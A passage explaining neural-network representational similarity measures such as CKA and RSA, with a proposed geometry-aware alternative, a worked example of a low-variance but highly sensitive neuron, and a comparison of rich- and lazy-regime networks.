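Bertram and colleagues recommend supplementing the standard measures with a comparison of how the neurons are organized. One option is the permutation distance from the family of shape metrics, though it was not one of the eight measures they tested.

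### Distances along a curved surface

In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) raise a separate objection, that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance depend on straight-line distances between a network's responses. They assume that the stimuli vary along a few continuous dimensions, so that the responses form a curved surface in the space of the network's neurons. Rolling up a flat sheet changes the straight-line distances between its points but not the distances along the sheet, so these measures rate the rolled and flat versions as dissimilar.

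Conversely, CKA and NBS can be close to 1 even when one network is much more sensitive to small changes in the stimulus. Suppose the stimuli vary in two independent features, s and t, each with variance 1. One network has two neurons with activations s and t. The other has the same two neurons and a third with activation 0.01 sin(1000t). The third neuron's variance is only 0.00005, so CKA and NBS both round to 1. But where the sine is steepest, a small step in t moves the second network's response about ten times as far as the first network's.

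Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose an alternative, metric similarity analysis, which compares how strongly the two networks stretch small steps in different directions. At each stimulus, it takes the ratio of the smallest to the largest relative stretch, then averages these ratios over all stimuli. In the example, the ratio is about 0.1 at the steepest points, whereas two networks with the same local geometry would have a ratio of 1.

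They applied the method to networks in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the internal features, and the "rich" regime, where the network learns new ones. They report that the two kinds scored as highly similar on the standard measures, but that the new method distinguished them. This result is mathematically possible because a difference in local stretching can have very little variance, but one could not predict from the mathematics that rich and lazy networks would differ in this way.
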